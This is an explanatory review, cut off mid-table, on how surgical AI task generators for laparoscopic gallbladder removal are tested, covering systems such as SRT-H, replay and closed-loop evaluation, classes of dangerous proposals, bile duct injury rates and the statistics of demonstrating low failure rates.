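# Evaluating the safety of AI task generators in surgery: what validation against recorded procedures can and cannot establish

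## What a surgical task generator does and how it can be tested

A surgical task generator is a model that takes in video and other signals from an operation in progress and proposes the next task, such as grasping the gallbladder, placing a clip or cutting a duct. Papers also call it a high-level policy, a planner or a surgical action planning model. The task is then carried out by an executor, which may be a surgeon who reads the proposal on a screen or a second model, the low-level policy, which turns the task into movements of robot arms. Task generators are still prototypes. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* (Pescio, Marzola and colleagues, 2026) puts most commercial surgical robots at level 0 on the usual scale of autonomy, which means no autonomy.

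*Surgical Action Planning with Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines the task. The model receives a visual history *H*, a sequence of video clips, and a goal *G* in plain language, such as a request for the next action in a gallbladder removal. It returns a plan *A* = {*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ} that should take the operation from its current state to the goal within *T* steps. Each action is one label from a closed set of *C* possible actions. The closed set matters for safety because a model of this type can propose only the actions its designers included, so it cannot propose "stop and get help" unless that is one of them.

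Unlike a task generator, a recognition model identifies what is happening now. Pescio and colleagues describe recognition models that find instruments, identify the phase of the operation, outline anatomy and score how well the surgeon has exposed it. An annotator can check these outputs against the video frame. A proposed task is harder to check because several next tasks may be acceptable, and the merit of each depends on what happens afterwards. *Generalized Recognition of Basic Surgical Actions Enables Skill Assessment* (2026) describes a recognition model that labels short clips with basic surgical actions and is right for 90.77% of gallbladder clips. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) then takes five consecutive clips and predicts the next action. Similarly, *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a camera assistant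 that recognises the phase, the step and the surgeon's current action before selecting its own action. In such designs, a recognition error can lead to a bad proposal.

### Gallbladder removal

Most of the data and experiments concern laparoscopic cholecystectomy, the removal of the gallbladder through small cuts with a camera and long instruments. The gallbladder is a sac under the liver that stores bile. A short tube, the cystic duct, connects it to the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine. The cystic artery supplies the gallbladder with blood. *Critical view of safety faster and safer technique during laparoscopic cholecystectomy?* gives the aim of the dissection as conclusively identifying the cystic duct and cystic artery, the only structures the surgeon needs to cut through.

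*A Digital Twin Approach for Contextual Assistance for Surgeons* describes the steps of gallbladder removal. The surgeon clears tissue away until the cystic duct and artery are exposed, closes them with clips, cuts them and frees the gallbladder. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a paper on testing surgical robot policies in a learned simulator, describes the clipping and cutting in more detail for a two-armed robot. The left arm pulls on the gallbladder, and the right arm brings the open clip applier around the duct, closes it, opens it again and withdraws. The clip has to stay on. After placing the third clip, the robot uses scissors to cut the duct between the second and third clips, which leaves it closed on both sides of the cut.

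The feared error is cutting the wrong duct. According to *Analysis of Failure to Achieve the Critical View of Safety*, most bile duct injuries happen because the surgeon mistakes the common bile duct for the cystic duct and divides it. Severe inflammation or unusual anatomy makes the mistake easier. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* describes variants of the mistake, which can involve an oddly placed duct from the right side of the liver or confusing the right hepatic artery with the cystic artery. A patient with a major bile duct injury may need several further procedures and a reconstruction of the bile ducts, may suffer repeated infections, and may die earlier. The injury is rare, occurring in 0.08 to 0.3% of laparoscopic operations according to *Scale and Safety*.

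Surgeons guard against it with the critical view of safety, which Steven Strasberg introduced in 1995. It consists of three anatomical conditions that the surgeon should confirm before clipping or cutting anything:

- The surgeon has cleared fat and other tissue from Calot's triangle, the small area between the gallbladder, the bile duct and the liver.
- The lower third of the gallbladder has come away from the cystic plate, the bed that attaches it to the liver.
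- The cystic duct and cystic artery are stripped bare, so that two structures, and only two, can be seen entering the gallbladder.

In around 10% of cases the surgeon cannot reach this view. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* reports Strasberg's advice for these cases, which is to recognise that conditions have become too hazardous for secure identification and finish with a safer "bailout" procedure. A good task generator for this operation therefore needs more than the correct sequence of steps. It should propose "clip" only once the three conditions hold, because the same proposal a few minutes earlier is dangerous, and in perhaps one operation in ten it should propose abandoning the standard plan.

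### From advice to automatic execution

Task generators differ in how much control the surgeon has over whether and how a proposal is carried out. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* defines two levels at which a robot does the planning. At level 3, the robot offers several strategies, the surgeon selects or revises one, and the robot executes it. At level 4, the robot picks the plan, and the surgeon only approves it and supervises. A generator that only gives advice falls below both levels, because it outputs a sentence and the surgeon decides what to do.

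Two planners built on language models come close to the approved-plan arrangement, though neither paper describes a separate step in which a surgeon approves the plan before the instrument moves. In *SuFIA* (Moghani, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2024), the surgeon types or speaks a command such as "pick up the needle and lift it". GPT-4 Turbo writes a plan in words and, on request, Python code that moves the arms. During the task, the code checks whether the object is in the expected position, and the model plans again if it is not. If the vision module cannot find an object, or the model cannot determine how to proceed, the model calls a function that returns control to the surgeon. The paper demonstrates this with a request to find a suturing site that the vision module could not locate.

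Moghani and colleagues' results are useful because they separate planning failures from execution failures, showing which part of the system needs repair, which a success rate alone would not. Of 60 trials, 40 in simulation and 20 on a real robot in the laboratory, 13 failed. Moghani and colleagues attribute nine of these failures to planning (a gripper not turned to fit the rim of a vessel, a wrong lifting height) and four to execution. Handing a needle from one real arm to the other failed in five of ten trials. Three of those failures were in execution, partly because the cable-driven arms did not go exactly where the code sent them.

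The second planner decides the order in which to suction pools of blood. In *From Decision to Action in Surgical Autonomy*, Zargarzadeh, Mirzaei and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, a picture with a box around each pool. The model ranks the pools. A separate agent, trained by trial and error in simulation, then moves the suction tool, and the software shows it only the next pool in the ranking. In simulated scenes with one actively bleeding pool, the tool cleared that pool in 128 time steps on average (about 2.6 simulated seconds) when it followed the model's ranking, against 363 with a random order. In scenes with a blood clot, the model tended to send the tool to the clotted pool first when given no guidance, and removing half the blood took 239 steps, slightly worse than the 222 with a random order. Adding a rule to the prompt to leave the clot for last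 reduced this to 151. The same agent moved the tool throughout, so the differences come from the choice of task. In this system, a human shapes the plan by adding context to the prompt.

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) reports the reverse arrangement, in which a surgeon selected each phase and a learned policy carried it out, removing the appendix from live rabbits. The experiment tests an executor and contains no task generator, although it is easy to misread as evidence about one.

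### SRT-H: tasks passed straight to a robot

The best-documented example at the automatic end is the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *SRT-H*), built to do the clipping and cutting in gallbladder removal without a surgeon at the controls. It consists of two models, a high-level policy that generates tasks and a low-level policy that moves a da Vinci surgical robot. Kim, Chen and colleagues tested it ex vivo, on eight gallbladders taken from pigs, and it completed the clipping and cutting on all of them.

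*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how the two policies work together. About every three seconds, the high-level policy receives the five most recent frames from the endoscope, the camera inside the operating field. It produces a task instruction, such as "place second clip on left tube"; a true-or-false correction flag; and a corrective instruction drawn from 18 classes of motion. The low-level policy receives only the corrective instruction if the flag is true, and only the task instruction if it is false. It combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and from cameras on the robot's wrists to generate roughly the next two seconds of motion.

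Suppose the clip applier has drifted past the duct. The high-level policy outputs the task "place second clip on left tube", sets the correction flag to true and adds the correction "move the right gripper away from me". The robot follows the correction instead of the task. Three seconds later, the applier is back in position, the flag returns to false and the robot resumes clipping. An error in the flag can therefore matter as much as an error in the task. If the flag stays false when the applier is off target, the robot continues from a bad position. If the flag is set to true unnecessarily, the robot makes a small movement instead of doing the task, which probably only causes a delay.

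The flag comes from how the team collected its data, which is described on the project page for *SRT-H* (2025). One set of demonstrations shows the tasks going normally, and the flag is false. For the other set, where the flag is true, the operator deliberately put the robot into a failed state, such as a missed grasp or misaligned grippers, and then demonstrated the recovery. The two sets came from more than 30 pig gallbladders and amount to about 18,000 demonstrations by the project page's count, or 16,000 labelled sequences by DeepLearning.AI's. One video on the page shows the clip applier closing in on both tubes at once until a correction directs it to a single tube. People can also steer the system with spoken commands and corrections, according to The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025). The robot pauses for a human to load clips and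 change tools.

Two features of this design limit the conclusions its results can support. First, SRT-H performs only the clipping and cutting, which come after the dissection that produces the critical view of safety. The hardest judgement in the operation, whether it is safe to clip yet, is therefore largely outside its task. Second, its instructions name a position, "left tube", where a surgeon would name an anatomical structure. "Left tube" means the cystic duct as long as somebody has prepared the tissue so that the duct is on the left. The failures named on the project page are failures of grip and aim, which a small corrective movement can fix, but such a movement cannot undo a cut to the common bile duct.

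How often a generator makes decisions is a design choice. SRT-H makes a new decision every three seconds. In *SurgeCount* (2026), a robot counts surgical sponges into a tray. Its low-level policy runs until it detects that the current task is complete, and only after that a vision-language model chooses the next command, following a written protocol in its prompt. Frequent decisions allow quick correction but also give the model more chances to switch commands halfway through a task.

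### Replay and closed-loop tests

The cheapest test is replay, also called offline or open-loop evaluation, which needs neither a robot nor a patient. The tester feeds the model a recorded operation and compares the model's proposals with what the surgeon did.

A model might propose "clip" while the recorded surgeon is still clearing fat from around the cystic duct. The surgeon goes on dissecting for another four minutes, so the tester records one mismatch. Perhaps the clip would have closed the common bile duct, or perhaps the anatomy was already clear and this surgeon was being thorough. The tester can't tell which from the recording, because it doesn't show what would have happened if the clip had been applied. The proposal also has no effect on the model's next input, which shows tissue the surgeon has cleared a little further rather than a clipped duct.

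In a closed-loop test, the executor places the clip, and the model has to generate the next task from frames that show the clipped duct. If the model chose the wrong duct, the natural next task is to cut that duct.

*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), a paper on assistive robots in general, identifies two assumptions behind replay: the robot never leaves the kinds of situation in the recording, and the human's goals stay fixed whatever the robot does. The paper models the failure of the first with an error probability that starts at ε₀ and rises with each error. If each error adds an amount *k*, the expected number of errors in *n* decisions is ε₀ × ((1 + *k*)ⁿ − 1) / *k*, as long as the probability stays below 1. With invented values of ε₀ = 0.05, *k* = 0.1 and *n* = 17, that gives about 2.0 errors. Replay would predict 17 × 0.05 = 0.85, because it resets the model after each decision.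 The real size of *k* in surgery has to be measured, and replay cannot measure it. The second assumption fails whenever a surgeon carries out the tasks, because a surgeon who sees "clip" on a screen may stop dissecting early, or may look again and catch the mistake.

A closed-loop test can still be unrealistic. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* closes the loop inside a world model, a learned simulator that generates the next video frames from the current frame and a robot action, so the policy sees only predicted images of what its actions do. A closed loop also mixes the generator's errors with the executor's, and the tester has to separate them afterwards, as Moghani and colleagues did.

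*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, orders evaluation settings by how much interaction and physical evidence they provide, from logged data through simulation to real-world trials. Evidence on surgical task generators comes from replay against recorded operations, off-policy evaluation (statistical estimates of how a different decision-maker would have fared), and surgeons' judgments of the proposals. It also comes from simulated operations, experiments on tissue and live animals, and live operating rooms, sometimes in silent trials that hide the model's output from the team.

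## Which failure rates matter and how many operations it takes to measure them

When a tester compares a generator's proposals with a recorded operation, some mismatches could seriously injure the patient and others make no difference, so the tester has to sort them into classes before counting them. Six classes are enough for gallbladder removal.

| Class of failure | Example | Result if the executor goes along with it |
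|---|---|---|
| Dangerous proposal | "Clip" while the common bile duct lies where the cystic duct should be | Possible injury |
| Missed stop | "Continue dissecting" when inflammation hides the anatomy | The operation carries on towards an injury that a bailout would have avoided |
| Right task, wrong time | "Cut the duct" with only two of the three clips on | One cut end stays open and leaks bile |
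| Right task, wrong structure | "Clip" with the right hepatic artery as the target | Part of the liver may lose its blood supply |
| Needless stop | "Call for help" with the anatomy in clear view | Lost time, and a surgeon who takes the next stop less seriously |
| Harmless difference | Clearing the back of Calot's triangle first, when the recorded surgeon began at the front | None |

The classes overlap. For example, a proposal to clip the common bile duct is dangerous, and it is also the right task on the wrong structure. Recording both labels is useful because evaluators need the danger label to estimate risk and developers need the cause to know what to repair.

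A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many of the mismatches are dangerous. Suppose two hypothetical generators are each tested on 1,000 decisions. Generator A agrees with the recorded surgeon 90% of the time, and its 100 mismatches are all harmless differences or needless stops. Generator B agrees 98% of the time but is much more dangerous, because 4 of its 20 mismatches are clips on the wrong duct.

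Scoring the parts of a proposal separately helps somewhat. In *When Imitation Learning outperforms Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Action Planning*, Boels, Robertshaw and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the next action in CholecT50, a set of 50 recorded gallbladder removals in which each action is labeled with an instrument, a verb and a target. They measured mean average precision, which is higher when the model ranks frames where an action occurs above frames where it doesn't. For the next action, the model scored 88.2% on the instrument, 68.1% on the verb, 52.5% on the target and 33.6% on all three together. Of the three parts, it was worst at predicting the target, which matters more than the instrument for avoiding bile duct injury. Even the target score doesn't measure how often proposals are dangerous, because confusing the gallbladder with the liver lowers it just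 as confusing two ducts does.

Models are similarly uneven when they judge whether it is safe to clip. *Sum-of-Checks* (You, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) split each condition of the critical view of safety into yes-or-no checks written with surgeons, and tested three vision-language models on them using 791 frames. The models reliably judged whether the camera had a clear view or an instrument was in the way. Their reliability varied much more on the anatomy, which determines whether clipping is safe.

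You et al. also scored an answer of "uncertain" as "no". That rule is sensible for a safety check. It prevents some dangerous proposals but also adds needless stops. A generator that answered "stop" to every frame would never make a dangerous proposal but would be useless, so a tester should report the rates of dangerous proposals and needless stops together.

### Rates per decision, per operation and per hazard

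The same failures can give very different percentages, depending on what the tester divides by. At SRT-H's pace of one decision every three seconds, a generator makes 800 decisions in a 40-minute operation. Suppose that 0.1% of its proposals are dangerous (an invented figure), an average of 0.8 per operation. A developer could truthfully report that 99.9% of proposals are safe. But suppose also that the operation has five hazardous moments, such as clipping and cutting, when a wrong proposal could injure the patient. If all the dangerous proposals fall at those moments, never more than one at each, the chance of a dangerous proposal at a hazardous moment averages 16%.

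Repeated errors inflate the count of dangerous proposals. If a generator makes a decision every three seconds and wrongly proposes "clip" for fifteen seconds, counting by decision gives five dangerous proposals, while counting by hazard gives one. The hazard count is usually better for estimating injuries, because the surgeon can clip the duct only once.

Surgeons face the same choice of denominator. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* describes an analysis of bile duct injury that uses Six Sigma, a quality control method from manufacturing. One major injury in 1,500 operations is 667 per million operations, but the analysis converts it to 95 defects per million "opportunities", which implies about seven opportunities per operation.

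The rate of missed stops should be calculated as a share of the situations that required a stop. If one operation in ten calls for a bailout, a generator that never proposes one is right about bailing out in 90% of operations but misses every bailout that was needed.

### From a dangerous proposal to an injury

A dangerous proposal harms nobody until someone or something carries it out. A chain of four factors connects the generator's errors to the patient:

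expected harms per operation = hazardous moments × chance of a dangerous proposal at each × chance that nobody intercepts it × chance that it injures the patient if carried out

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an operation has 5 hazardous moments and the task generator has a 0.01 chance of making a dangerous proposal at each. The surgeon or a safety check misses one in ten dangerous proposals, and half of those missed cause an injury. The injury rate is then 5 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0025, or one injury in 400 operations. If the robot acts on its own and nothing intercepts the proposals, the third factor becomes 1 and the rate rises to one in 40.

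Replaying recorded procedures can help estimate how often a task generator proposes something dangerous, provided that somebody judges which proposals are dangerous. Only trials with working surgeons can measure how often surgeons intercept those proposals.

Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer, because the factors tend to be high in the same operations. Inflamed tissue that causes the model to make a mistake may well cause the surgeon to miss it. Suppose that one operation in ten is hard. In the easy operations, the chance of a dangerous proposal at each moment is 0.002, and the surgeon misses 5% of such proposals. In the hard ones, the chance is 0.082, and the surgeon misses 55%. Averaged over all operations, the two figures are still 0.01 and 0.1, but the expected harm is now 0.0115 injuries per operation, or one injury in 87 operations. A tester can avoid this error by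 measuring how often surgeons catch the dangerous proposals that the generator actually makes, rather than a convenient set of easy ones.

Missed stops need a similar calculation. Suppose one operation in ten requires a stop, the generator misses 20% of these, the surgeon also carries on in half of the missed cases, and one in ten of those ends in injury. Missed stops then add 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one injury in 1,000 operations. Apart from the one in ten, these numbers are invented too.

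### How often surgeons injure the bile duct

*Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues, 2025) provides injury rates to compare with the one in 400 (0.25%) in the invented example. It used the records of 737,908 hospital inpatients aged 66 or over on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, from 2010 to 2021, and counted an injury only if the patient needed surgical reconstruction of the bile duct within a year. The rate was 0.23% for ordinary laparoscopic operations and 0.72% for robotic ones, in which a surgeon controls the robot. The generator alone would therefore cause about as many injuries as laparoscopic surgeons do.

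Whether injuries caused by the generator add to those caused by the surgeon depends on who carries out the tasks. If a robot acts on the generator's decisions instead of the surgeon's, the generator's injuries replace the surgeon's. If a surgeon acts on the generator's advice, the surgeon can still make mistakes that the generator didn't cause, so the total is the injuries from both, minus any that good advice prevents.

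Published rates of bile duct injury vary widely, partly because researchers count different injuries. Burns, Connor and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy*, pooled 31 studies and found 18,259 injuries in 6,513,599 operations, a rate of 0.28%. Among the larger studies, one from the UK found 0.09% when it counted only injuries that needed reconstruction, and one from Sweden found 1.46% with a broader count. Rates also depend on the patients. In the pooled data, acute inflammation of the gallbladder multiplied the odds of injury by 1.74, and being male multiplied them by 1.27.

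Repeated inflammation seems to be worse still. In *Early cholecystectomy for recurrent versus first-time cholecystitis*, Edblom, Enochsson and colleagues (2026) studied 34,925 early operations for acute inflammation recorded in the Swedish national registry. Surgeons injured the bile duct in 0.4% of patients having their first episode and 1.1% of those with a previous episode.

| Patients | Injuries counted | Rate | Source |
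|---|---|---|---|
| US Medicare, laparoscopic | Needing reconstruction within a year | 0.23% (1 in 435) | Mullens and colleagues |
| US Medicare, robotic | Needing reconstruction within a year | 0.72% (1 in 139) | Mullens and colleagues |
| Planned laparoscopic operations | Major / all | 0.1% / 0.4% | *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* |
| Emergency laparoscopic operations | Major / all | 0.3% / 0.8% | *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* |
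| Sweden, first acute inflammation | All in the registry | 0.4% | Edblom and colleagues |
| Sweden, recurrent acute inflammation | All in the registry | 1.1% | Edblom and colleagues |

The robotic figure is disputed. Mullens and colleagues found that the robotic rate was roughly three times the laparoscopic rate in low-, medium- and high-risk patients alike, which counts against the common defence that surgeons choose the robot for harder patients. Low-risk patients who had robotic surgery had a higher rate than high-risk patients who had laparoscopic surgery (0.47% against 0.33%). But the review *Robotic Cholecystectomy* cites series by experienced surgeons, covering more than 4,000 robotic operations, with major injury rates of 0.0 to 0.1%. Another review, *Management of Iatrogenic Bile-Duct Injury After Cholecystectomy, 1995–2025*, cites a comparison of matched acute-care patients in which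 the rates were nearly equal, at 0.37% for robotic and 0.39% for laparoscopic surgery. Part of the Medicare excess may come from surgeons who were still learning to use the robot.

For a generator that drives a robot, the laparoscopic rate is the fairer benchmark whichever side is right, because the patient could have had a laparoscopic operation instead. The benchmark should also be recent, because a generator that only matched the surgeons of the 1990s would do worse than more recent surgeons. *Validation of the new “Brandenburg Acute Bile Duct (BABD) injury classification” system* cites an analysis of 307,788 operations in which the injury rate fell from 0.69% in 1994–1999 to 0.22% in 2010–2014.

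### What a run without failures can rule out

A generator that gets through *n* operations without an injury could still have a true injury rate well above zero, because a short run can be lucky. If the chance of injury in each operation is *p* and operations are independent, the chance of *n* operations without an injury is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli use the same model in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* to give the chance of at least one failure as 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

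The upper limit at 95% confidence is the failure rate *p* at which *n* operations would produce no failures only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is small.

| Operations without a failure | Highest rate still compatible, at 95% confidence | Shortcut 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
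| 10 | 25.9% (1 in 4) | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% (1 in 34) | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% (1 in 334) | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% (1 in 1,002) | 0.1% |

SRT-H completed eight operations on pig gallbladders without a failure, which puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate at 31%. Lowering that limit to the Medicare laparoscopic rate of 0.23% would take about 1,300 operations without a failure, and lowering it to the 0.1% rate of major injury in planned operations would take about 3,000.

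This limit applies to surgical papers too. *A single-center experience of over 600 cases of robotic cholecystectomy* reports no major bile duct injuries in any of three matched groups and compares this with the usual laparoscopic range of 0.08 to 0.3%. One bile leak made up 0.8% of a group, which suggests that each group had about 125 patients. Zero injuries in 125 patients is compatible with a true rate as high as 2.4%, and zero in all 375 with a rate as high as 0.8%, which is well above the laparoscopic range.

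Many good generators would also fail this test. One with a true injury rate of 0.23%, equal to that of the Medicare laparoscopic surgeons, would have only a 5% chance of completing 1,300 operations without an injury. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 0.017%, about thirteen times lower. A tester can allow one injury, but the limit then rises from about 3/*n* to 4.7/*n*, and the test needs over 2,000 operations.

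Even for the critical view of safety, Burns and colleagues found no statistically significant link between its use and fewer injuries. Two of the studies they reviewed compared it with other ways of dissecting and had too few injuries to detect a difference. In another, only 12.4% of the operation notes described the view correctly, so it is hard to know how often the surgeons had obtained it. The studies could easily have missed a real benefit, so the result is only weak evidence against the critical view. But it suggests that it will be difficult to show that one task generator is safer than another by counting injuries.

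The formula also requires the tested operations to resemble those in which hospitals will use the generator. Testing it in 1,000 planned operations on low-risk patients gives no limit on the failure rate for inflamed gallbladders. Somebody must also follow the patients for long enough to find the injuries. Mullens and colleagues allowed a year for the repair operation.

### Why thousands of frames can amount to ten operations

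Counting video frames instead of operations seems to get around the shortage of operations. According to Boels and colleagues, the test set in the usual split of CholecT50 has 21,895 frames, sampled at one per second. If a generator made no dangerous proposals on any of them, putting 21,895 into the formula would give an upper limit of about 0.014% per frame.

But the frames come from only 10 operations. Two frames a second apart are nearly identical, and all frames from one patient show the same anatomy. A generator that mistakes one patient's common bile duct for the cystic duct will probably repeat the error for minutes, but it may never make that error in the next patient.

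Statisticians correct for such clustering with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of frames per operation and ρ is the correlation between errors in frames from the same operation. Dividing the total number of frames by the design effect gives the number of independent frames that would carry the same information.

CholecT50's test split has 21,895 frames, or about 2,190 per operation. If the correlation between failures in the same operation (ρ) is 0.05, an illustrative value rather than a measured one, the design effect is 1 + 2,189 × 0.05, or about 110. The frames then provide as much information as about 200 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures rises from 0.014% to about 1.5%.

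Sampling the same videos more often barely helps. At two frames per second, the set would have 43,790 frames, still equivalent to only about 200 independent ones. Ten more operations would roughly double the effective number. The result also depends heavily on ρ. The original frames are equivalent to about 960 independent ones at ρ = 0.01 and only 50 at ρ = 0.2. Papers would be more useful if they reported ρ separately for each class of failure. Timing errors may be scattered through an operation, but a misreading of the anatomy, the kind of error that injures people, is likely to persist and so raise ρ.

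Hard cases are even rarer. If surgeons cannot reach the critical view in one operation in ten, a random set of ten operations has a 35% chance of containing no such case. A test on that set could not measure missed stops of this kind, however many frames it used.

### Can testing alone show that a rate is low enough?

Engineers debated this problem for aircraft software long before surgical task generators existed. Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so seeing one failure would take over a million years with one copy under test, or 114 years with 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined the same problem in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508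 recommends probabilistic testing but accepts that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Butler and Finelli also reject predicting reliability by fixing faults one by one and extrapolating the improvement. In one program they examine, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Developers of task generators have a similar problem whenever they retrain a model after a failure, because the recorded operations without failures were done with an older model and the new one may have new faults.

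In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the report, it takes 275 million miles without a death to show a rate no higher than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This calculation also follows the 3/*n* rule. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety before the cars go on sale.

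Failure rates are much easier to measure in gallbladder removal than in aircraft control. An injury rate of 0.23% over an operation lasting an hour or two is about one or two per thousand hours, at least ten thousand times higher than the rates that Butler and Finelli call ultrareliable. Measuring it takes thousands of operations, which is expensive but would not take a million years. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that ignoring this possibility may mean missing chances to reduce risk.

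Replay speeds up testing further. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time, and a generator with five hazardous moments per operation fits that description. Replaying 1,200 recorded operations would give 6,000 proposals at those moments, which a computer could produce quickly. As they warn, though, somebody must still judge whether each answer is right. Replay also covers only one factor in the risk chain. Counting injuries directly would mean exposing 1,300 patients to an unproven generator, which the testing was meant to avoid.

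One reply to Kalra and Paddock is that developers already have some confidence in a car's safety before it reaches the road. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list by a co-author of a paper revisiting their problem, points out that developers take many precautions first. The useful question is how much the driving adds to their confidence.

Suppose that earlier tests justify 90% confidence that a generator injures one patient in 10,000, and the only alternative is that it injures one in 100. After 300 operations without an injury, Bayes' rule raises that confidence to 99.4%. Without the earlier evidence, the same 300 operations would show only that the rate is probably below about 1%. But if the alternative is one in 1,000, they raise the confidence only from 90% to 92%, because a generator with that injury rate would also usually complete 300 operations without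 an injury. Prior evidence therefore reduces the number of operations needed only if the earlier tests made moderately high injury rates unlikely, as well as very high ones.

Another option is to count milder, more frequent failures. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, proposed counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags will still protect people in driverless cars. He estimated that this would take 1 million miles, which 100 cars could drive in a year. In planned gallbladder removals, counting all bile duct injuries (0.4%) instead of only major ones (0.1%) would cut the number of clean operations needed from about 3,000 to 750. Counting dangerous proposals would cut it much further. In the invented chain, these occur about once in 20 operations, and about 60 clean operations would be enough to show a rate below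 that.

Bishop's shortcut works if the ratio of severe to mild failures stays the same, and there is less reason to expect that with a generator than with surgeons. Surgeons cause minor leaks and major injuries through a mixture of slips and misjudgements, and a generator's mixture may differ. It might rarely place a clip badly but choose the wrong duct more often than a surgeon does, causing few mild injuries and too many severe ones. Weighting each failure by its likely severity partly solves this problem, since a clip on the common bile duct then counts for far more than a small leak. But this requires estimates of the weights, which for dangerous proposals are the last two factors of the risk chain, interception and injury.

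## Comparing proposals with what the recorded surgeon did

Most published scores for surgical task generators come from replay. Annotators divide each video into stretches in which the surgeon is doing one thing, and label each stretch with an action. The tester then stops the recording at some point and checks whether the model's proposal matches the label on the next stretch. Agreement is the share of proposals that match.

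*SAP-Bench* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple version of this design. It draws on 74 recorded gallbladder removals, 50 from CholecT50 and 24 from HeiChole, another public collection. Xu and colleagues kept the middle of each operation, from the dissection of Calot's triangle to the freeing of the gallbladder from the liver, and labelled 1,226 clips with one of five actions: dissection, tissue retraction (holding tissue aside), vessel clipping, coagulation (sealing tissue with heat) and aspiration (suction). The model gets the last frame before a new clip begins, along with a written summary of the operation's steps and safety rules, and gives three ranked suggestions. Xu and colleagues tested seven models on the benchmark's 1,152 frames.

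The five labels limit what the test can detect. None of them names a structure, so a clip on the common bile duct and a clip on the cystic duct count as the same answer. There is also no "stop" label and no separate label for cutting the duct. The definition of dissection includes cutting tissue, so if an annotator labelled the most dangerous cut in the operation at all, it would probably get the same label as clearing away fat.

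### How testers count a match

Top-1 agreement is the share of frames on which the model's first suggestion matches what the surgeon did next. Top-3 agreement counts a match if the surgeon's action is among the model's three suggestions.

*Surgical Action Planning with Large Language Models* introduced relaxed agreement, which also counts a proposal as correct if it matches the action after the next one. The rationale is that surgeons can often swap the order of two steps without harm. That is fair for suction and retraction, but the most important error in clipping is doing it too early, and the relaxed rule can count that as correct. If the surgeon dissects and then clips, a model that proposes "clip" before the dissection gets full credit. A video segment of dissection in CholecT50 lasts three minutes on average, so the rule can accept a proposal to clip three minutes before the surgeon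 thought the anatomy was ready.

Some models output a confidence for every action instead of a short list, and testers can score these with mean average precision, the measure that Boels and colleagues used. For clipping, for example, the tester ranks all the frames from highest to lowest by the model's confidence that clipping comes next. At each frame where the surgeon did clip next, the tester calculates what share of the frames up to that point were clipping frames. If the only two clipping frames rank first and third, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and their mean, the average precision, is 0.83. The final score is the mean of the average precisions for all actions.

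Mean average precision counts rare and common actions equally, so a model can't score well just by favouring dissection. But it measures only ranking. A working generator needs a cut-off above which it proposes "clip", and mean average precision doesn't show how many wrong clip proposals a given cut-off would let through.

### A fixed answer against seven models

Dissection makes up almost half of the clips in SAP-Bench, so testers should check how well a program would do if it ignored the picture and always gave the same answer. The table compares the seven models with such a program. It always lists the three most common actions in each dataset, which are "dissection, retraction, coagulation" for CholecT50 and "dissection, retraction, clipping" for HeiChole. The last row is for a program that names three different actions at random.

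| Model | CholecT50 top-1 | CholecT50 top-3 | CholecT50 relaxed top-3 | HeiChole top-1 | HeiChole top-3 | HeiChole relaxed top-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 36.8% | 46.7% | 79.3% | 57.3% | 64.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o | 34.6% | 77.8% | 97.6% | 59.2% | 83.1% | 94.7% |
| Step-1o | 34.5% | 69.4% | 95.1% | 53.9% | 76.7% | 90.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 29.0% | 73.9% | 96.5% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 95.3% |
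| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 57.4% | 83.8% | 46.3% | 66.4% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.9% | 77.5% | 95.6% | 46.3% | 79.1% | 90.2% |
| GLM-4v | 18.0% | 81.1% | 96.8% | 29.7% | 86.0% | 97.1% |
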